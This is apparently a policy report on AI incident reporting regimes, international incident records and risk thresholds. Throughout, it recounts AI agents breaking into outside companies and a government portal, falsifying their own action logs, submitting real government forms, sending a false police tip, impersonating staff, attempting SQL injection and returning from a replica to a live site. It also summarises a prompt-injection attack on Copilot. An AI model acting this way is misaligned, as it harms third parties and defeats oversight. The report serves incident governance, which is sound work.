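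OpenAI also admitted failures unrelated to the models' motives. Its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. The company estimates that the version it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It has since told staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a very severe alarm is false.

### What the outside investigators could examine

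OpenAI let METR, the nonprofit evaluator, examine the incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. It also corrects OpenAI's July statement that the models broke in to steal the answers to the test. It concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many could already produce the answers but believed that the scorer would disqualify them for obtaining the answers in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check,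 so attacking another company served no purpose.

A company that believed the first account might try to prevent a repeat mainly by hiding its answer keys. If the second account is right, the company should probably also worry about what agents believe about how they are graded.

The investigation had several limits, most of which METR states openly:

- OpenAI set the scope. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records that METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later.
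- It left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.
- OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, apart from the basic terms of the engagement. METR stated that, except where its report notes otherwise, no redaction removed information important to its conclusions.
- The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and describe those agents as often unreliable.
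- About 7% of the records they evaluated contained small falsifications, which the agents under investigation had inserted to disguise what they were doing.

METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that while drafting and negotiating redactions it had kept in mind that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A public investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to weigh that risk.

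The most important gap for regulators is how OpenAI handled the early warnings. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted appropriately on what it knew and when. The public therefore knows about the 27 June decision to let the test continue only because OpenAI chose to include it in its own report.

### California's answer

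Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told Mission Local that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deceptive models could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena had gone through the law's conditions in July. The statute excludes evaluations only if they were designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, although Mission Local describes it as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met this condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about the condition on deception, since the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered the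 condition on catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy.

The August reports strengthen the case on deception because they show that agents had worked out how to falsify records of their own actions, and that some had done so. Whether the incident met the test for catastrophic risk remains open, though OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" for the world, which makes it harder to argue that the incident revealed no added danger. California's reading is defensible, but a reasonable official could have reached the opposite conclusion.

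Little would have changed for the public if the law had required a report. OpenAI would have had until early August to file a short confidential report, and by then it had published more than the law requires. The reporting threshold will matter more when a company does not want to disclose an incident.

### Did the EU duty apply?

A European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the British and American think tank GovAI, also reports that OpenAI told the EU authorities. It adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation afterwards.

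It is less clear whether OpenAI had to notify anyone. Fischer and Presta note that the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance. The strongest argument for a duty to notify is probably that the attack caused serious harm to property, since Hugging Face had to repair and secure its systems. That argument would require treating the cost of the clean-up, or the loss of control over data, as property damage.

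*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's internal research model, which did most of the damage, was never meant for release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents were acting on real systems, but the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" for planned trials. On the wording alone, those who argue that the Act does not apply seem to have the better case. That is awkward, because a developer's most capable and least restricted models are often unreleased.

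The press has often called the Commission's response an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) uses that word in its summary, and so do Fischer and Presta. What the Commission has actually done is request information:

- On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal letters. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that each was titled "Simple request for information", and that providers of the most capable models got extra questions about Article 55.
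- More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A letter did not mean that the Commission suspected the recipient of anything in particular.
- In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, again spoke of "requests for information". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, says the AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient.
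- By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

The distinction has legal consequences. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that under Article 91 the AI Office can demand information and fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers. Under Article 92 it can also evaluate a model, with access to the model and its source code. An open letter that Uuk summarised on 24 November urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The Commission had announced none of these steps. It was still gathering information, backed by a credible threat of enforcement. This went further than California's response, though not as far as the headlines suggested.

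### The Medicare portal

No reporting law applied in the Australian case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

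The public learned of it 97 days later:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI had recorded it internally | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From then until Albanese told the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

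OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which partly explains the first delay. The second delay was deliberate, and the company later apologised for it.

The email caused further delay. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", and the message went unread in the public inbox for almost 36 hours. Services Australia then treated it like any other report of a software flaw and first checked that the flaw was real, which staff confirmed on 15 September. The news took four more days to reach the National Office of Cyber Security and the country's AI Safety Institute, the bodies best placed to ask whether the agent had entered other systems.

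Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might have been compromised. Prime Minister Albanese described the hack in a speech at the UN and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. His government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

A reporting deadline would have helped less than the political reaction implied. If Australia had had a rule like California's, but extended to cover this break-in and counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour rule would have required the report 26 days earlier. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI had the break-in on record, or the nine days it took for the news to move through the Australian government.

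### Google and Anthropic

Google's delay over Gemini, which Fischer and Presta recount, was different because an outside laboratory was running the test. The American state laws and Article 55 require only the developer to report, even though a laboratory that sees a model escape during its own test may know first and have better records.

Anthropic has disclosed more incidents without waiting for journalists to report them. During the summer one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and the company published a detailed account. In October it disclosed two stranger cases, which Hoefer describes.

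In the first, Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

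In the second incident, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

Neither case seems to meet the EU's definition of a serious incident or any state's definition of a critical safety incident. The visa applications look like a control incident under the federal definition, as Hoefer argues, because the model left the environment Anthropic had assigned it to. The false tip probably qualifies too. Both harms were small, but a false report to the police could have sent armed officers to someone's home, which is a good reason to count such cases before one causes serious harm.

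In both the Philadelphia and the Medicare cases, the company took longer to notice what its model had done than to tell the people affected. The deadlines in Article 73 and in California's law start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report than one that monitors them well. Article 55 comes closest to requiring companies to look for incidents, since it requires them to keep track of serious ones, but a company with only that duty can easily miss the small failures that come first.

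## What would a shared international incident record need?

Reporting laws mostly require companies to report incidents to one government. A shared international record would have to collect these reports without discouraging companies from making them, and release enough detail for other countries to protect themselves.

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied how nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides, handle this problem. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, they break the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

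| Choice | Options | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Companies are more candid when a report can't hurt them, but victims may want someone to answer for the harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers, business users, employees, victims or outsiders; to a regulator, another public body or a private database | More sources give a fuller picture but more duplicates; a regulator can act on a report, but people may trust a body that cannot punish them more |
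| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | One system can handle an event that is all three, but details that help prevent accidents can also help attackers |
| Closeness to harm | A flaw, a flaw that people are exposed to, a near miss, or actual harm | Earlier reports offer more chances to learn, but many will be trivial |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | A duty reaches reluctant companies, which may look for loopholes; voluntary reports can cover small failures, if anyone sends them |
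| Anonymity | Open, confidential (only the recipient knows who reported) or anonymous | Anonymity protects employees but makes it hard to ask them further questions |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, an audit or regulatory action | Stronger action can fix more problems but may discourage the next report |

The choice of goal affects the other design choices most. Learning works best when reports are confidential and go to a body that can't punish anyone. Accountability calls for publicity, a legal duty to report and a regulator with the power to act. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both. An international body would probably have no power to fine companies, so its record is better suited to learning. National regulators could run their own systems for accountability.

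In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a record of only the serious ones would leave out most of what could be learned.

Mandatory reporting can change behaviour too. American state laws that made companies report data breaches to the attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10% on average. But where states exempted encrypted data, companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. An exemption for "research models" could create a similar loophole in AI reporting.

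### How aviation separates investigation from blame

Aviation has gone furthest in separating learning from accountability. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries of the airline, the aircraft's registration, its designer and its manufacturer can each appoint a representative. Police and courts can still pursue anyone at fault in separate proceedings.

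Under similar rules for AI, Australia would have led an investigation into the Medicare breach. The United States, as OpenAI's home country, could have sent a representative to help obtain the company's records.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no power to regulate airlines. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this separation between companies, regulators and investigators is essential, because without it companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

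Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can confidentially report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), which proposes a global record of AI incidents in finance, gives gross negligence as the exception. The aviation system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

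NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents has proved difficult to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but a trusted host was evidently not enough to attract and keep members. Only 23 of the 800 US railroad companies took part, and some later left because they thought the programme was ineffective.

### Would this work for AI?

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would report as willingly as airlines. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, barely exist in the AI industry. AI incidents also occur in many industries, so no single regulator knows everyone involved.

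Removing names would protect an AI company less than it protects a pilot. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a knowledgeable reader could often identify the company from the date or the model's abilities. Other countries may also need to know which model was involved, and that would reveal the company.

A detailed incident report can do damage if the wrong people read it, because it may reveal how a company trains its models or describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how testers hid instructions in an email that got Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Publishing the text of such an email before Microsoft had fixed the flaw would have shown attackers what to write.

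Drawing on input from 23 experts, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that attackers may also target the reporting system. An international database full of unfixed weaknesses would be an obvious target. It would be safer to leave the most sensitive evidence with national offices and store only a reference to it centrally.

Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. It is unclear how much they use this agreement, which does not by itself help a government whose systems are exposed.

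Some people also object to the no-blame principle itself. Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that describing OpenAI's agents as "going rogue" obscures the company's responsibility for the conditions that made the Hugging Face breach possible. A no-blame investigation could also obscure that responsibility. OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards for its test, which is different from a pilot misreading an instrument by mistake.

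But Annex 13 doesn't exempt anyone from legal liability. An AI investigator working under similar rules could still report that staff let a test continue after an alarm, and leave a court to decide whether that was negligent. Independent investigation therefore seems likely to carry over from aviation to AI better than voluntary reporting. Developers have so many reasons to stay quiet that reporting serious incidents probably needs to be a legal duty.

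### Seven recommendations, and the objections to them

In September 2026, Zaheed Kara of GovAI made seven recommendations for improving US state and EU reporting rules. The recommendations matter beyond the US and EU because an international record would depend on the reports that such rules produce.

1. Make companies report near misses. Regulators might drown in trivial reports, and companies might stop looking for problems that they would have to disclose. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries, recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. A woman quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* suggests the same division. A reasonable compromise would be to require reports of a few clearly defined near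 misses, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test.

2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Both the Hugging Face and the Medicare breaches happened during a company's internal work, so this would close a large gap. Companies could object that training constantly produces odd behaviour and that reports on unreleased models would reveal their plans. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters, and allowing companies to combine and anonymise them.

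3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI, which invited the investigators back twice to deal with questions and gaps in the data. Another company might not have done so. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. This would expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets, and few outsiders have the skills to do it.

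4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. But an identifying tag helps only if the operator attaches it and the agent can't remove or forge it, and OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own records. A simpler step, which NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends, is for developers to open a channel for reports from affected outsiders.

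5. Specify which data developers must preserve. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, which may be too short to catch an attack that someone plants gradually. It also doesn't specify how to record an agent's use of tools or changes to its memory. The drawback of keeping more is that logs can contain personal data and trade secrets, so a leak would do more harm. Even so, the case for this recommendation is strong. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach months later because it still had records of what its agents had done.

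6. Test safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. But Hoefer points out that an account of what engineers knew, and when, is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A broad shield could deprive victims of their best evidence. A narrower one would protect the report but not the logs and emails behind it.

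7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out and share the lessons. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) supports the reasoning, noting that merely collecting information about incidents doesn't reduce risk. The difficulty is that a regulator may lack the expertise to judge whether a repair works. Rivals that exchange safety information may also worry about competition law, so governments would need to clarify what it allows.

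Another way to encourage candour is to require a refundable deposit. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers pay one when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. This could suit an international record that has no power to fine, but a deposit large enough to matter to OpenAI or Google would keep smaller companies out unless they paid less.

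### A stricter regime for national security

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) defines an incident differently. Ortega, of Apollo Research, proposes a three-phase regime that draws on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the system can't help a technically skilled user without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in the case. If such a user found and exploited a flaw with the system's help, the developer would have to report it, even if nobody was hurt.

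In the second phase, the developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response. In the third, the agency would investigate the cause, with extensive access to the system. It could then require all relevant developers, including those that had not had an incident, to improve their safeguards.

The definition includes near misses and can adapt as models gain new abilities. But it also gives developers a reason to write vague cases, because an event can't easily weaken a vague claim. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to approve the wording. The proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it would have missed the unreleased agents of 2026, although Ortega notes that developers could also write such cases for internal use.

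Secrecy is the main problem for an international record. An agency that handles threats to national security will be reluctant to show its files to foreign governments, and developers may be less candid with an agency that can order changes to their products. The record might contain only a brief notice that an incident occurred, at least until the danger has passed.

### Open models and small deployers

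When someone runs an open-weight model privately, its developer has no record of what it does and so can't report incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that reporting must extend to everyone in the chain from developer to user. Matias and Zhang wrote the paper for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab in response to New York's RAISE Act, which applies to models that are expensive to train.

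In Matias and Zhang's most worrying example, University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang would look at how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control, because a model's training cost would not reveal this danger.

The Future Society notes that developers understand the model and deployers see its effects, but their contracts typically stop them from seeing each other's data. When something goes wrong, each has only part of the evidence and can plausibly blame the other. A useful reporting rule would let investigators see both parties' data despite these contracts.

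A clinic or small shop that uses an AI agent may struggle to report incidents, because it probably has no safety team and may not keep good logs. It also may not think to tell the government. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had problems with products told the retailer or service provider, while only 10% told a public agency.

Small deployers should probably have to report little, and the companies that supply them should report more. A shop could fill in a short form, and its supplier could add the model version and logs. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center works somewhat like this for accidents and pollution, taking reports in one place and passing them to the right agencies. Incidents involving open models are harder to document because there may be no supplier to ask, so the record would also need reports from security researchers and victims.

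### One report from filing to publication

A near miss from October 2026 illustrates how the pieces might fit together. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on Epoch AI's live website, where they impersonated its staff and attempted an SQL injection, which tries to make a website run an attacker's database commands. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they twice recognised it as a copy and returned to the real one.

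Nobody was harmed, and no law required either organisation to disclose the episode, but both published accounts. In a shared system, they could have started with a confidential filing. Trajectory would have sent a short notice with the date, the countries and models involved, and whether the agents were still running, then added the details later. The office receiving it would have known who sent it and could have asked questions. Epoch could have filed its own account under the same case number.

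A national office would then check the report against both organisations' logs, warn anyone still at risk and decide how to classify the event. Under the OECD's definitions it would probably be a hazard, because no harm occurred. Under the US agencies' definition it may be a control incident, because the agents kept returning to a site after Trajectory had diverted them from it. The record should keep both labels.

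The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires countries to have a national reporting system before they join its international one. National systems filter out events with no wider lessons, but the same requirement for an AI incident record would exclude many countries and let a government withhold an embarrassing report. The international body could avoid this by accepting reports directly from countries without a national office and receiving a brief notice of every case that national offices open.

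Next, the national office would remove sensitive details. It could prepare different versions for different readers:

| Reader | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Investigators in the reporting country | Full logs, exact commands, names of the staff whom the agents impersonated |
| Other national offices and AI safety institutes | Models and tools, the order of the agents' actions, how they recognised the copy |
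| The public | A short account, the type of failure, the instruction never to give up, what the firm changed |

Every version should keep the instruction because it probably contributed to the agents' persistence, even if a company in a similar case would prefer to call its prompts a trade secret. Sharing the middle version across borders would need legal agreements. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act provides one route. Arnold and Llerena explain that it lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

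The international body would then look for similar cases. A search for attacks on websites would return too many results, but comparing the agents' recorded steps would find a closer match in Anthropic's visa case, where a model also left a practice copy for the real website. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they are enough to warn testers that they still need to block an agent's access to the real website when they give it a replica. A person should confirm any match that software suggests before anyone issues a warning.

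Finally, the body would publish an entry with a permanent number, stating which facts both organisations had confirmed and which came from only one. It should also publish how long each stage took. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes a similar criterion for judging countries: whether they have published official records of how they received, handled or reported specific incidents.

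Neely thinks Trajectory and Epoch stayed honest because each knew the other would publish. A confidential system could remove that pressure, so the rules should set a publication date when the case opens and allow a delay only for a stated reason, such as a flaw that still needs fixing.

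## At what level of risk should someone intervene?

A shared record can show where AI systems have failed, but only after the fact. People set an intervention threshold beforehand so that nobody has to decide in the moment, when there are usually reasons to carry on. OpenAI's staff let their cybersecurity test continue after the alarm of 27 June 2026. The 30-minute rule the company adopted afterwards is a simple threshold.

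Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, distinguish four main kinds of threshold by what they measure:

| What it measures | How | What it misses | Usual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | A count of arithmetic operations | Small but dangerous models, and how people use a model | Closer testing, extra legal duties |
| What a model can do | Tests, and trials with human volunteers | Abilities that testers fail to draw out or that the model hides | Stronger safeguards, or a pause if none are good enough |
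| Estimated risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Dangers nobody has thought of | More scrutiny before a decision on release |
| Red lines | Whether a system can do, or does, something forbidden | Gradual movement towards the line | Stopping development or withdrawing the system |

### Computing power

A developer can work out how much computing power a training run uses from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would together reach 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in about 29 days.

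The EU set its threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations. Crossing it brings extra duties, including reporting serious incidents under Article 55. A US executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26.

The main advantage of this measure is that a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can also check the figure. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, partly because developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations as training methods improve. The University of Toronto's computer worm, for instance, needed only publicly available models. In a public consultation run by Schuett and colleagues, one participant warned that a threshold set too low would subject too many models to scrutiny, while one set too high would be "decorative". Computing power is therefore most useful for deciding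 which models to test first.

### What a model can do

OpenAI's safety framework contains a capability threshold that the company has already had to apply. It rates a model's cybersecurity abilities as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

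On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing, slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold. It still planned to release Astra, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features.

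OpenAI was right to act on doubt alone in August. Although a test can prove that a model has an ability, failing the test doesn't prove that the model lacks it, especially now that models often recognise when they are being tested. A rule that applied only after a test had proved the ability would give developers a reason to test less thoroughly.

Developers also have to decide how much help from a model is too much. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Suppose that 5 of 100 novices can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure alone, and 20 of 100 can do so with the model's help. The success rate has quadrupled, but it has risen by only 15 percentage points. This model would exceed a threshold set at three times the original success rate, but not one set at an increase of 20 percentage points. Whether a model crosses the threshold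 can therefore depend on whether developers measure the relative or the absolute increase.

### Estimated risk

Aviation has a mature risk threshold. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so nobody can confirm the figure by flying one aircraft and waiting. Engineers can instead measure how often the parts fail and calculate the figure from those rates. If an aircraft has two independent systems and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

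AI developers can't yet do an equivalent calculation with any confidence. At a meeting the OECD held in Paris with Britain's AI safety institute in February 2025, participants pointed out that frontier systems change constantly and have many uses, and that there is little data on past incidents.

The multiplication also works only if the failures are independent, and copies of the same AI model share the same weaknesses. Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to supervise another, and each makes a dangerous mistake in one case in 100. If the mistakes are independent, both copies go wrong together in one case in 10,000, but if the mistakes have the same cause, both could go wrong in as many as one in 100. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't independent either, since they adopted one another's goals.

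OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety arguments before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges how hard it will be to make these arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Some participants in Paris replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That is a good reason to start work on risk estimates, though it doesn't make today's estimates reliable.

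### Red lines

Schuett and colleagues define a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards surround it. They list five that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increasing its own power and influence
- substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
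- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

Astra shows why the choice between a red line and a capability threshold matters. A model that can break into many well-protected systems without guidance can probably also cause serious financial losses. OpenAI's framework would allow the company to release such a model with strong enough safeguards, but no safeguard would be enough under the scientists' red line on cyberattacks. However, a strict ban would also keep the model from defenders, who could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers find them.

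In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed a wider set of red lines in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes the discussion and presents ideas that had notable support but were not a consensus. Some concern how people use AI, for example that no AI system should be able to launch a nuclear weapon by itself or decide a criminal sentence. Others concern abilities, such as "superhuman persuasion" that shifts the beliefs of large numbers of people.

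The lines about use are easier to state and sometimes easier to check. It is clear whether a court lets software decide sentences, unless a judge approves every suggestion without reading it. Persuasion is harder to judge because it is a matter of degree, and its effects vary between people and may appear late. Self-improvement is harder still. The participants noted that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any limit would look arbitrary.

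At a November 2024 expert meeting reported by the OECD (2025), participants compared thresholds to speed limits, which make sense where danger rises steeply beyond a certain value. If danger rises gradually, a single threshold is harder to justify, and several levels with increasingly strict safeguards may work better.

### What experts thought in 2024

Schuett and colleagues conducted the first survey on thresholds for advanced AI, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in August 2025. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statements fell under 13 questions, including who should set thresholds, how to justify them and what should happen when a system exceeds one.

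| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies should pause if a system crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Companies should pause if a system exceeds a capability threshold and they lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
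| Some thresholds should use computing power | 0.28 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should not trigger a strict rule, because risk estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

These are averages, so they don't show what share of respondents agreed. A score of 0.00 could mean that most respondents had no strong view or that agreement and disagreement balanced out. Schuett and colleagues give a few percentages in their text, mostly for uncertain responses. For example, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, and 13.7% didn't know whether there should be at least two levels of computing threshold.

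Private-sector respondents were less keen on using computing power to choose models for closer testing, rating the idea −0.17 on average, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. But all five private-sector averages in that comparison are exact twelfths, which suggests they may come from as few as 12 people.

Schuett and colleagues describe their results as suggestive. They didn't ask whether thresholds are a good tool, so their questions may have encouraged respondents to assume that they are. About 61% of the respondents who gave a country lived in the United States, Britain or France. The survey also well predates the agent incidents of 2026, which might have changed opinions on when to pause.

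### A worked example

Suppose a government sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance that an AI system causes an event that kills 1,000 people. (These numbers are invented.) At that limit, the expected number of deaths is 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 0.1 a year.

Ten experts assess a new system. Nine estimate the chance at one in 1,000,000 a year, and the tenth estimates it at one in 100. The government could read these estimates in several ways:

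| Reading | Chance per year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's estimate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 times lower |
| The average of all ten | About 1 in 1,000 | 10 times higher |
| The most pessimistic estimate | 1 in 100 | 100 times higher |

If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct figure to compare with the limit, and the system exceeds it. The majority's estimate hardly affects the result. The system would meet the limit only if the pessimist had less than about a 1% chance of being right, and few governments could be that sure the pessimist is wrong about a new technology.

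The next step is to find out why the experts disagree. Suppose that they break their estimates down like this:

| | Majority | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts at misuse per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that it then kills 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of the event per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |

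Testers can't safely test the last step, but they can attack the safeguards. If they make 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. The pessimist's estimate would then fall to 10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 10,000, which is the limit. This assumes that the tests resemble real attacks and that the system doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

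Until those results arrive, the government should refuse a general release but could allow a small, vetted group to use the system. If vetting cut the expected number of serious attempts from ten a year to one every ten years, even the pessimist's estimate would fall to the limit. The government should not let the developer publish the model's weights, because nobody could recall them if the pessimist was right.

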